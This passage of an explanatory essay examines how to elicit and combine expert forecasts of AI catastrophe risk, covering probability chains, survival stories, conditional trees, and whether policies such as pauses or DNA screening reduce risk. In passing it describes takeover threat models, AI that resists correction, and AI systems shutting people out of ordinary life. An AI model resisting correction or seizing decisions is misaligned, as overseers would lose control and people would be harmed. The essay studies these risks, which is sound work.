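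The result also depends heavily on small choices. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Splitting the risk into steps is probably more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a number.

The chain also covers only one cause. Carlsmith excluded catastrophes in which AI gives dangerous people more power, so B could accept all six of his probabilities and still think hostile use is the larger danger. A minister who wanted to compare causes would need a separate chain for each.

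### Four components, but no experts' numbers

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner combine adding and multiplying in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their formula has two paths to catastrophe:

*p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄*

Here *p₁* is the probability that transformative AI (AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people) arrives. *p₂* is the probability that, if it arrives, it takes over society's most important decisions. *p₃* is the probability that, if it takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start. *p₄* is the probability that an AI with good goals at first isn't corrigible, meaning it resists correction if those goals later turn out to be wrong or to have harmful side effects.

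A minister can use the formula, but not the total alone, to compare how much different measures would reduce the risk. For someone who puts every component at 50%, the first path contributes 12.5 percentage points and the second 6.25, for a total of 18.75%. If alignment research halved *p₃* and changed nothing else, the total would fall only to 15.6%, because some of the additional AI systems that started with good goals would go wrong later. Halving *p₂*, the chance of a takeover, would lower the total to 9.4%. Someone with these beliefs should therefore want alignment research to cover corrigibility too, and should take a close interest in measures that keep people in charge.

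Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the four components, so they chose values to match the headline estimates of well-known people and warned readers not to attribute the values to those people. For Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, they used 100%, 30%, 30% and 50%, which give 19.5%. But 100%, 20%, 90% and 75% give the same result. In the second set, a takeover is less likely but almost always ends in catastrophe. A survey would therefore have to ask for the components directly. It would also have to ask about accidents and deliberate misuse, which the formula leaves out.

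### Reasons for expecting survival

An expert can also begin with the reasons why AI might not destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), three philosophers, identify four in *AI Survival Stories* and argue that each calls for a different response:

| Why humanity survives | What this suggests doing |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
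| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment: powerful AI has no goal that would lead it to destroy humanity | Fund alignment research and treat AI systems as partners |
| Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Fund monitoring and shutdown tools |

They treat these as four layers of safety, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. The probability of doom is the product of the four chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if every layer has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if every layer has a 90% chance. Doom here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, and the figures cover the next few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with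 a survey's figure for 2100.

One of their examples is an "alignment fan", who gives alignment a 50% chance of working, oversight 40%, a ban 20% and a technical plateau 10%. Multiplying the four chances of failure gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 21.6%. Someone who swapped two of these numbers, giving a ban 50% and alignment 20%, would also get 21.6% but would have much more reason to campaign for a ban.

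The two people might even disagree about preventing accidents. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, no government bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that people who expect a ban to save humanity may have reason to prefer a law that makes companies pay for accidents to a licensing system that tries to prevent them. They don't conclude that anyone should let a particular accident happen, since preventing it may barely affect the chance of a ban. Their historical evidence on whether accidents lead to bans is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and no country has banned them for it.

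The total depends on which layers are listed. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the philosopher Leonard Dung's point that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive for a reason that isn't on the list. For example, well-aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones. If that had a 50% chance of working when everything else failed, a total of 6.25% would fall to about 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues still think their list covers most of the plausible ways to survive.

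Carlsmith's chain has the opposite fault. It gives a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by a route that skips one of his steps. He would have added a percentage point or two to account for such routes. Asking experts for both kinds of estimate would give a rough range, but only if the probabilities they enter are about right.

### Early events that would change an estimate

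Steps and survival stories show what an expert believes now, while a conditional tree also records what would change the expert's mind. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this method for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees* (2024), interviewing 3 superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks for about an hour each.

Each participant first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The participant then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would substantially change that estimate, and estimated the probability of extinction if the event happened. The interviewer usually repeated this for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, so that the answers formed a path of increasingly strong warning signs. The institute's staff turned the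 answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome.

Eight superforecasters then scored the questions, spending about a minute on each of the 75 and around 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. A question scored well if the event was reasonably likely and the answer would change the forecaster's probability of extinction a lot. The researchers expressed the score as the percentage of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

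They call this value of information, but it measures how much an event would change a belief rather than how much it would improve a decision, as the minister's calculation does. An event that moved an expert from 20% to 30% could score well even if the expert would recommend the same policy either way.

The researchers compared 13 of their interview questions with 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but this could be chance because there were so few forecasters.

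Interviews therefore seem to be a good way to find warning signs, though the comparison was an easy one because people on forecasting platforms don't choose questions for this purpose. The best question asked whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would then fail to respond effectively. Even that question removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty, and its score depended heavily on one forecaster's strong opinion.

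A minister could use the trees to decide what to monitor. Among the questions about 2030, the top warning sign for both the superforecasters and a separate group of 11 concerned experts was AI systems shutting many people out of ordinary life, for instance by freezing their money or preventing them from voting.

If nobody had built an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their probability of extinction by 1.5, and the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. The experts may have pictured a world with powerful but misaligned AI, while the researchers suggest that the superforecasters pictured a world without powerful AI. A minister who saw only the event on a list of important indicators would not know whether to be alarmed by it.

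The researchers didn't ask for causal links, and a warning sign may not be a cause of the risk. If revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubled every two years until 2030, the superforecasters would on average multiply their estimates by 2.5. But a tax that kept revenue down wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk, because fast-growing revenue may only be a sign that AI is becoming more capable.

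Conditional questions are also hard to answer consistently. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and puts the risk of extinction at 10% if it happens, their overall risk must be at least 5%, so an answer of 3% would contradict their other two. Forecasters in the study often made this mistake at first, and the survey software asked them to revise their answers.

### How the questions can bias the total

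Asking for more detail can push an estimate up or down. People tend to give a higher total when someone lists the ways an event could happen, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. The list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked, which may improve the estimate. But they may also be reluctant to give any item less than 1%. An expert who would have put the total risk at 2% could then give 1% to each of eight causes, for a total of 8%. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues may contain a related effect, since the group asked about one specific cause gave a higher median than the group asked about all causes.

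Long chains can have the opposite effect. Suppose each of six steps has a true probability of 95%, for a product of 74%. If an expert avoids sounding too certain and answers 85% every time, the product falls to 38%, and every extra step would reduce it further. Experts may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone asked about Carlsmith's step 5 should imagine that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, but may instead answer for today's world.

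Carlsmith knew of these problems, which Yudkowsky had described as the "multiple stage fallacy". He checked his answer by compressing the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated the steps as reasons why humanity would be fine, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He admitted that these checks were weak because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He warned that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to go wrong, so asking for a single number isn't necessarily safer.

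A survey could reduce both biases by asking for the total as well as the parts and showing experts any mismatch. It could also split the panel at random and give each half a different list of causes. If the half that saw eight causes gave a much higher total than the half that saw three, the organisers would know that the list had affected the answers.

### When the smaller cause is the better target

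Even an unbiased breakdown doesn't show how much any policy would reduce each part of the risk. Suppose an expert puts 15 percentage points of risk on misaligned AI and 5 on hostile use, and a government can fund only one of two programmes. The expert thinks an alignment programme would remove a tenth of the misalignment risk, or 1.5 points. The other programme would make companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, and the expert thinks it would remove 60% of the hostile-use risk, or 3 points. On these estimates, the DNA programme would remove twice as much risk, although it deals with a cause only a third as large.

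The shares do limit how much each programme can achieve. A programme that acts only on hostile use can remove at most 5 points, so an alignment programme that halved the larger risk, removing 7.5 points, would beat any such programme. A side effect could also change the result. If better alignment made AI more useful to attackers and raised the hostile-use risk by a tenth, the original alignment programme's benefit would fall from 1.5 points to 1. The government can't calculate these effects from the 15 and the 5, and would have to ask the expert how large each risk would be with each programme in place.

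## Asking for the risk under each policy

A minister choosing between programmes needs to know how likely each expert thinks a catastrophe is under each policy. These estimates were easy to supply for experts A and B because both are invented. Real experts find them harder to give, partly because "if there is a pause" has two meanings that can lead to opposite advice.

### What the question has to fix

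Suppose the minister asks how likely an AI catastrophe is if there is a pause. One expert may picture American companies stopping for six months, and another may picture a treaty that binds China for 20 years. A usable question fixes the policy, who carries it out, when it starts, what the baseline is and which outcome counts. For example:

*Suppose that on 1 July 2027 the United States and China both start to enforce a three-year ban on training AI models with more computing power than any model has used so far. What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI will have caused the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population?*

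The expert then answers the same question with the baseline in place of the ban.

Experts can misread even a fairly specific policy. In its June 2026 panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The US government's order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came two days after the survey closed, but it didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. If the survey had asked for the risk "if a government restricts a model", some experts would have pictured an order like this one, and others a ban before release.

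The baseline can be ambiguous too. The median expert in that survey gave a 50% chance of such a restriction by 2030. So "the government carries on as it does now" could mean that it keeps today's rules whatever happens, or that it reacts to events as experts expect, possibly by restricting a release. A new policy will usually look more useful against the first baseline.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the Delphi study of 272 experts, defined its baseline clearly but left the policy vague. In the baseline, business as usual, organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no further measures aimed at AI. Under that scenario, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, where "catastrophic" could mean as little as a million deaths or $100 billion in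 damage. In a second scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", only five types stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

The experts evidently thought mitigation would help, but a minister can't tell which measures they had in mind. The fall from 18 listed risks to 5 may also overstate the benefit, because a risk that dropped from 10.5% to 9.5% would leave the list. All 24 types of risk stayed above 5%.

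The outcome should cover every cause of catastrophe. If the minister asked only about AI escaping human control, both A and B would say that a pause lowers the risk, and their answers would leave out B's fear of hostile use. Experts also need to know whether to account for how other countries would respond. A pause by the United States looks safer if China's behaviour stays fixed than if China speeds up to take the lead, and the minister presumably wants an estimate that allows for China's response.

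### Observing a pause and imposing one

An expert can treat "if there is a pause" as news, imagining that they learn a pause has happened and working out what else is probably true in that world. Or they can treat it as an action, imagining that the minister imposes a pause on the world as it is today. The two probabilities differ when something else makes both a pause and a catastrophe more likely.

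An alarming incident could do that. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI causes one in the coming year, before the government decides whether to pause:

| | Chance | Chance that a pause follows | Risk of catastrophe without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 20% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| No incident | 80% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

In this example a pause always helps. It removes a third of the risk after an incident and two-fifths of it otherwise.

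An expert who hears that a pause has happened will infer a 75% chance that there was an incident, because the overall chance of a pause is 16% and 12 of those 16 points follow an incident. The risk is then 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 6%, or 16.5%. If the expert hears instead that there was no pause, the chance of an incident is only 8 in 84, and the risk is 11.9%. Both answers are correct, but a minister who compared them would wrongly conclude that a pause adds 4.6 percentage points of risk.

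If the minister imposes a pause regardless of events, the chance of an incident stays at 20%. The difference lies only in the weights:

*observed pause: P(incident | pause) × 20% + P(no incident | pause) × 6% = 16.5%*

*imposed pause: P(incident) × 20% + P(no incident) × 6% = 8.8%*

Ruling out a pause gives a risk of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%, or 14%. Imposing a pause therefore lowers the risk by 5.2 points, even though catastrophe is more likely in the worlds where a pause happens. Statisticians write the risk in those worlds as P(catastrophe | pause) and the risk if a pause is imposed as P(catastrophe | do(pause)).

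The benefit of an imposed pause depends on the baseline. If the government is left to react as predicted in the table, the overall risk is 12.6%, so imposing a pause lowers the risk by 3.8 percentage points rather than 5.2.

The bias can also run the other way. Perhaps only cautious, competent governments would agree on a pause, and such governments would manage AI well even without one. Comparing worlds with and without a pause would then overstate how much the pause reduces the risk.

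AI models make this mistake with real questions. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a member of the forecasting company asked Anthropic's Opus 5 for the probability of an event caused mainly by AI that does more than $1 billion of damage, both if the US legislature passed a pause on frontier AI training before the end of 2026 and if it did not. Opus 5 answered about 62% with the pause and about 8% without it.

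The risk is almost eight times as high with a pause because of the circumstances in which Opus 5 expected one, so the numbers don't show that a pause would make a disaster more likely. Opus 5 gave the pause just a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that a Republican Congress would adopt it within weeks only after a severe shock. A world with a pause, it wrote, is "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". The forecast is a sensible answer to the first meaning of the question, but it doesn't help a legislator decide how to vote.

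### Wording the question as a decision

FutureSearch tries to get the second kind of answer by changing the instructions. It tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with a decision maker who will choose soon, to treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and to assume that the rest of the world responds realistically to each choice.

The company believes this works when a single person makes the decision, supplies the background, decides soon and can't easily reverse course. Each condition removes a reason to speculate about how the decision came about. If a committee might take a year to act, for instance, the forecaster has to think about what would persuade it during that year.

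A grant-maker who decides alone whether to fund an application meets all four conditions. A national pause meets them poorly, because hundreds of legislators would vote on it and a later government could repeal it. The company offers no corrected figures for the pause. Its evidence that the method works is that the forecaster's reasoning reads like good advice, which is a reasonable start, but a forecaster can give convincing reasons for a wrong number.

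In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the same problem with an election. He imagines someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues, even if voting for them doesn't harm the economy. Prediction markets can't settle the causal question because they can pay out only on events that people can observe.

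Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that a forecaster could build a causal answer from many conditional ones. In the pause example, the forecaster would estimate the risk with and without a pause, first in worlds that have had an incident and then in worlds that have not, and would average the estimates for each policy using the original 20% and 80% as weights. Ten yes-or-no factors would give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI model.

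The method works only if the list contains every important factor that affects both the policy and the outcome. The factors must also come before the policy. For example, if a pause would prevent some incidents, comparing worlds with the same number of later incidents would hide part of the pause's benefit.

Current models may not yet be good enough at the individual questions. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year earlier that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to ranked the models below the best superforecasters at conditional questions but expected gradual improvement. The institute was working on a new test.

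### Experiments in Freeciv

Nobody can rerun the next 25 years with and without a pause, but researchers can replay a computer game from a saved position. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which rival societies build cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation's treasury will exceed a certain amount. The researchers then continue the game and score the answers.

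To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing and ran the altered copy. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. In normal play, a civilisation must discover how to become a republic before it can switch, so one that does may already be ahead in science. Changing the saved game makes a civilisation a republic whatever its scientific progress, just as a minister might impose a pause whether or not there had been an incident.

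They checked whether telling a model about the change brought its forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game. On average, it did for all nine models. The gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These gains are small compared with the models' average Brier scores on ordinary questions about the game, which ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

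A test with another model, Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a dummy condition that changed nothing, so conditional wording alone did not make its forecasts worse. When the condition was a real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. The model responded to the content of the change, but it forecast the altered game much worse than the original.

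The experiments do not yet show whether a forecaster can tell an observed change from an imposed one. To test that, the researchers would also need questions about civilisations that became republics by themselves, which the first release leaves out. Lee and colleagues describe the two interventions as demonstrations and point out that the game's opponents follow fixed rules and do not adapt as people would. This is a serious limitation for AI policy, where much of the argument about a pause concerns how China would adapt. Alexander argues that the game may still show how much accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions, even if the real world is harder to forecast on all three.

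### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

The fullest study of how experts expect safeguards to change a catastrophic risk is about biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first with no assumptions and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

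The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

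The first safeguard would require AI companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models secret and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass their restrictions. Under the second, major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and screen orders for anything suspicious.

Together the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. That removes about two-thirds of the total risk and nearly 90% of the increase from AI, which had raised the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the reduction means at least 850 fewer expected deaths in a single year.

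These figures are much closer to what a minister needs than a headline estimate is. Each is tied to specific measures, the people who must carry them out, a year and an outcome. The figures also avoid part of the problem with the pause, because the experts assumed the same AI capability with and without the safeguards. Otherwise, an expert might have reasoned that governments would impose screening only once AI had become frightening, and so treated screening as a sign of danger.

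But the 0.4% applies to the two safeguards together, and they have very different drawbacks. Keeping weights secret gives up the benefits that Ronacher, Narayanan and Kapoor see in openness, while screening DNA orders does not. If screening alone would bring the risk down to 0.5%, secrecy would lower it by only another 0.1 percentage points, and a minister might decide that wasn't worth it. If screening alone would leave the risk at 1%, secrecy would lower it by another 0.6 points, and the case for it would be much stronger. The reduction can't simply be split evenly between the safeguards, since both might stop the same attacker. To compare them, a minister would need four risk estimates from each expert: with neither safeguard, with screening alone, with secrecy alone and with both.

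The study also shows how quickly a condition can go out of date. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and its partner SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists.

If the 1.5% was right, the experts' baseline should then have risen to about that level. A later survey suggests that other forecasters saw no such rise. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

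These were different people, and some may not have known about o3's result. But the meaning of the condition may also have changed. An expert who imagined AI passing the test by early 2026 probably imagined that AI had also advanced unexpectedly fast in other ways, some of them more dangerous than passing the test. When a model did pass, forecasters could see that those other advances had not happened. The pause causes the same confusion, because that condition also implies other changes.

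### A laboratory check on the forecasters

The later survey was mainly about an experiment that could show whether forecasters understood what AI causes. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 novices for an eight-week trial and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without language models or both, including some models with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups would show the effect of giving people access to the models, rather than differences between people who seek out such help and people who don't.

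Before the results came in, the 77 forecasters estimated what share of each group would complete three basic laboratory tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did slightly worse than the group without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The forecasters had expected models to more than double the success rate. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the largest errors, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners.

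The trial shows that experts can be badly wrong about the effect of a single, well-defined change over eight weeks, so their estimates for a national pause over 25 years deserve at least as much doubt. It doesn't show that current models give no help, because it used models from the summer of 2025, which are far weaker than today's.

An error in estimating how much risk AI adds also affects the estimated value of a safeguard. In the earlier study, AI added 0.95 points of risk and the safeguards removed nearly 90% of that. If AI really added only 0.2 points, equally effective safeguards would remove about 0.18 points, not 0.85. The minister might still want them, but would have reason to spend less.

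Even so, the result changed the forecasters' estimates of the danger only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of an outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a future trial found that a quarter of the novices with models succeeded and only 5% of the others did. In that case, the median would rise to 0.7%. Parry and colleagues also found that the forecasters' estimates moved noticeably closer together after they had seen the results and one another's answers. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

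A minister could use such answers to write a policy that can change with the evidence, such as requiring DNA screening now and restricting open weights if a later trial found a large effect.

### Attempts to cover AI policy more broadly

Restrictions on AI development itself are harder to study than DNA screening. In the spring of 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 forecasters and subject experts for a two-day workshop on policies against misaligned AI. Five or six people answered each question on average, and the published figures are their medians:

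| Policy | Outcome | Without the policy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on how programs can call language models | AI agents repeatedly improve their own software | 90% | 67% |
| Those limits plus a ban on publishing powerful models' weights | The same | 90% | 60% |
| Limits on computing power for training | More than 10 developers at the frontier in 2030 | 51% | 68% |

The last row is a side effect. If the leading companies can't pull ahead by buying more chips, more rivals can keep up with them, which might intensify the race. The group that discussed this thought the slower progress would outweigh this effect.

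The risk in the first row probably reflects other policies as well as limits on calls to models. Participants gave those limits a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027, and gave a 5% chance to both the limits and a ban on publishing weights. So five-sevenths of the worlds with limits also had the ban. If the risk is 60% with both policies and averages 67% over all worlds with limits, it must be about 84% with limits alone. That figure is very rough because small groups answered the questions. Still, unless the question rules it out, "if the government adopts X" can mean "if the government adopts X and the other things it would adopt at the same time".

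The workshop's forecasts also suggest that forecasters expect restrictions to follow incidents. Participants gave limits on computing power a 30% chance by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first, and a 10% chance otherwise. "Moderate" meant serious enough that a senior politician of a major power would express concern in public. If such a catastrophe had an even chance of happening, one would have occurred in 75% of the worlds with limits and 44% of those without. Limits would therefore be associated with catastrophes even if they had no effect on safety.

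Metaculus warned that the forecasts were not authoritative, and some of them now look wrong. The outcome they forecast is another problem for a minister. An agent that improves its own software is a step towards one cause of catastrophe, but the workshop did not estimate how much that step would raise the probability of catastrophe under each policy.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published estimates in 2025 that do concern a final outcome, AI takeover. Greenblatt put the risk at 7% with the highest of five levels of effort to prevent it, and at 75% with the lowest. These two figures describe Greenblatt's views far better than any single figure between them. If the estimates are right, most of the danger depends on how much effort people put into preventing a takeover.

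The 68-point gap still doesn't measure the effect of a policy, because a level of effort describes how seriously governments and companies take the problem, and a minister can't choose that for everyone else. Worlds with great effort may also differ in other ways. Governments might try hardest after clear evidence that AI is dangerous, in which case the gap understates how much their effort reduced the risk. Or they might try hardest where they already trust one another, in which case part of the gap comes from that trust. Greenblatt's figures also leave out B's main worry, hostile use, because they cover only takeover by AI.

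The Automated AI Risk Outlook may eventually provide estimates for a wide range of policies. Its launch paper contains preliminary forecasts under policy scenarios, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five policies, four causes and three deadlines make 60 questions, which would exhaust most experts, but AI models could answer them again every week. However, one of the Outlook's four original models is Opus 5, which associated a pause with a 62% chance of disaster. The wording of the scenarios will therefore matter at least as much as the quality of the forecasters. Any rise or fall in risk under a policy should come with the models' reasons, so that readers can check which meaning of "if" the models used.

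### Slow and rapid progress

The expert panel's conditional forecasts look as if they could settle the argument about slowing AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute gave the panel two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe were:

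| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, and no government can simply choose that. Progress might be slow because of a treaty, a technical obstacle, a recession or a war that destroyed the main chip factories. These would have very different effects on the risk, and an expert who puts the risk at 1% if progress is slow is averaging over all of them. The estimates therefore don't show that a deliberate slowdown would cut the risk by 2050 from 5% to 1%, as a campaigner might say.

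To get from these figures to a policy effect, the minister would need to know how much the policy changes the chance of each scenario and whether it changes the risk within them. Suppose rapid progress has a 50% chance under the baseline, everything else is slow progress, and a pause would cut the chance of rapid progress to 20%. If the pause affected nothing but speed, the risk by 2050 would fall from 3% to 1.8%:

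*baseline: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%*

*pause: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%*

That is a reduction of 1.2 points, much less than the 4-point difference between the scenarios. If a pause by the United States alone let a hostile state take the lead and raised the risk under slow progress from 1% to 4%, the total under the pause would be 4.2%, higher than the baseline. The panel's forecasts are compatible with both results.

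The panel's written reasons do offer some support for a slowdown. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. This is a causal claim, so it would also apply to a pause, as long as people used the extra time well. Some panel members also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe on this scale could happen, so their estimates already include a policy response that nobody asked them to describe.

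The Outlook's published forecasts about capability have the same limitation. Each of its models predicts the best AI system's score on a capability index six months later, and then assumes that the score will be at the 75th percentile of that prediction. Under that assumption, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high as in the models' ordinary forecast. This helps a government judge how worried to be if a surprisingly strong system appears, but not what would happen if it kept such a system off the market.

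### Asking for a sufficient policy

Instead of P(doom), Yudkowsky proposes asking for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The advantage of this question is that it makes people say what they would do. Two experts who both put the risk at 20% might discover that one would be content with compulsory testing while the other wants a worldwide halt. People who have argued for years about whether AI is a tool or an agent might find that they want the same law.

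Taken literally, the question may have no answer, because if a strict treaty and a technical safeguard would each be enough alone, neither is necessary. Asking only for a sufficient policy solves this if experts can name a package of measures. They would probably still focus on drastic measures and overlook modest ones. Seven measures that each removed a tenth of the remaining risk would together remove just over half the original risk, but nobody would call any one of them sufficient.

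The answer also depends heavily on how much risk the expert considers acceptable. A put the risk at 9% under a pause and 29% under a race, B gave the reverse, and both put it at 14% under the hedge:

| Highest acceptable risk | Policies sufficient for A | Policies sufficient for B |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Hedge, pause | Hedge, race |
| 10% | Pause | Race |
| 5% | None of the three | None of the three |

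With a threshold of 15%, A and B can agree on the hedge. At 10% they recommend opposite policies, and at 5% neither can suggest any, although each still believes that one of the policies would cut the risk by more than half. A minister who is told "none" doesn't learn which policy would help most. A minister who has the experts' estimates for each policy can find the sufficient ones at any threshold, but can't recover the estimates from the name of a sufficient policy.

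## Combining detailed answers from several experts

If 20 experts each estimate the risk by cause and under each policy, most ministers will want the 20 sets of numbers combined into one. The organiser has to choose a type of average, as with headline estimates, but also has to choose when to average. Averaging the experts' estimates for each part and then calculating the risk can give a very different result from calculating each expert's risk and then averaging.

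### Steps or totals

Suppose experts C and D agree that a catastrophe would take two steps. AI would have to escape human control, and people would then have to fail to regain it.

| | AI escapes control | People fail to regain control | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| D | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Both experts put the risk at 9%, so the average of their totals is 9%. But an organiser who averages their probabilities for each step and then multiplies the averages gets 50% × 50%, or 25%, nearly three times either expert's estimate. Taking the geometric mean of the odds at each step also gives 25%, because odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 average out to even odds.

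For any two experts, a short formula gives the size of the gap. Call their probabilities for one step *x₁* and *x₂*, and for the other step *y₁* and *y₂*:

*average of the totals − product of the averaged steps = (x₁ − x₂) × (y₁ − y₂) ÷ 4*

For C and D this is 0.8 × (−0.8) ÷ 4, or −16 percentage points. The gap has the opposite sign if one expert is more worried about both steps. A pessimist who answers 90% twice and an optimist who answers 10% twice also average 50% on each step, but their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Readers can't distinguish this panel from C and D if a survey publishes only the average for each step. Field's respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent, so real panels may be closer to the pessimist and the optimist. Multiplying the average steps would then understate the panel's average risk.

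Averaging experts' answers step by step distorts the overall estimate less when their disagreements are milder. In a six-step chain like Carlsmith's, one expert might give 90% to each of the first three steps and 50% to each of the rest, while another does the reverse. Both experts reach an overall probability of 9.1%. Averaging their answers gives 70% for each step, which multiplies to 11.8%.

Whether 9% or 25% is the better figure for C and D depends on why they disagree. C may expect clumsy systems to escape often and get caught, while D expects that only a formidable system could escape. Combining C's frequent escapes with D's formidable systems would then describe a future that neither expects, and if either expert is right, the risk is 9%. But C and D may instead have made separate mistakes about each step. In that case, averaging their answers for each step would cancel some of the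 mistakes, and 25% would be more sensible.

Choosing answers by expertise could change the result even more. If C is the authority on escapes and D on regaining control, the organiser might multiply C's 90% by D's 90% and report 81%. If their specialities are reversed, the same procedure gives 1%.

### The doctrinal paradox

Courts with several judges have a version of this problem, which legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

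| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins by two to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on each of the two premises and apply the law to the results.

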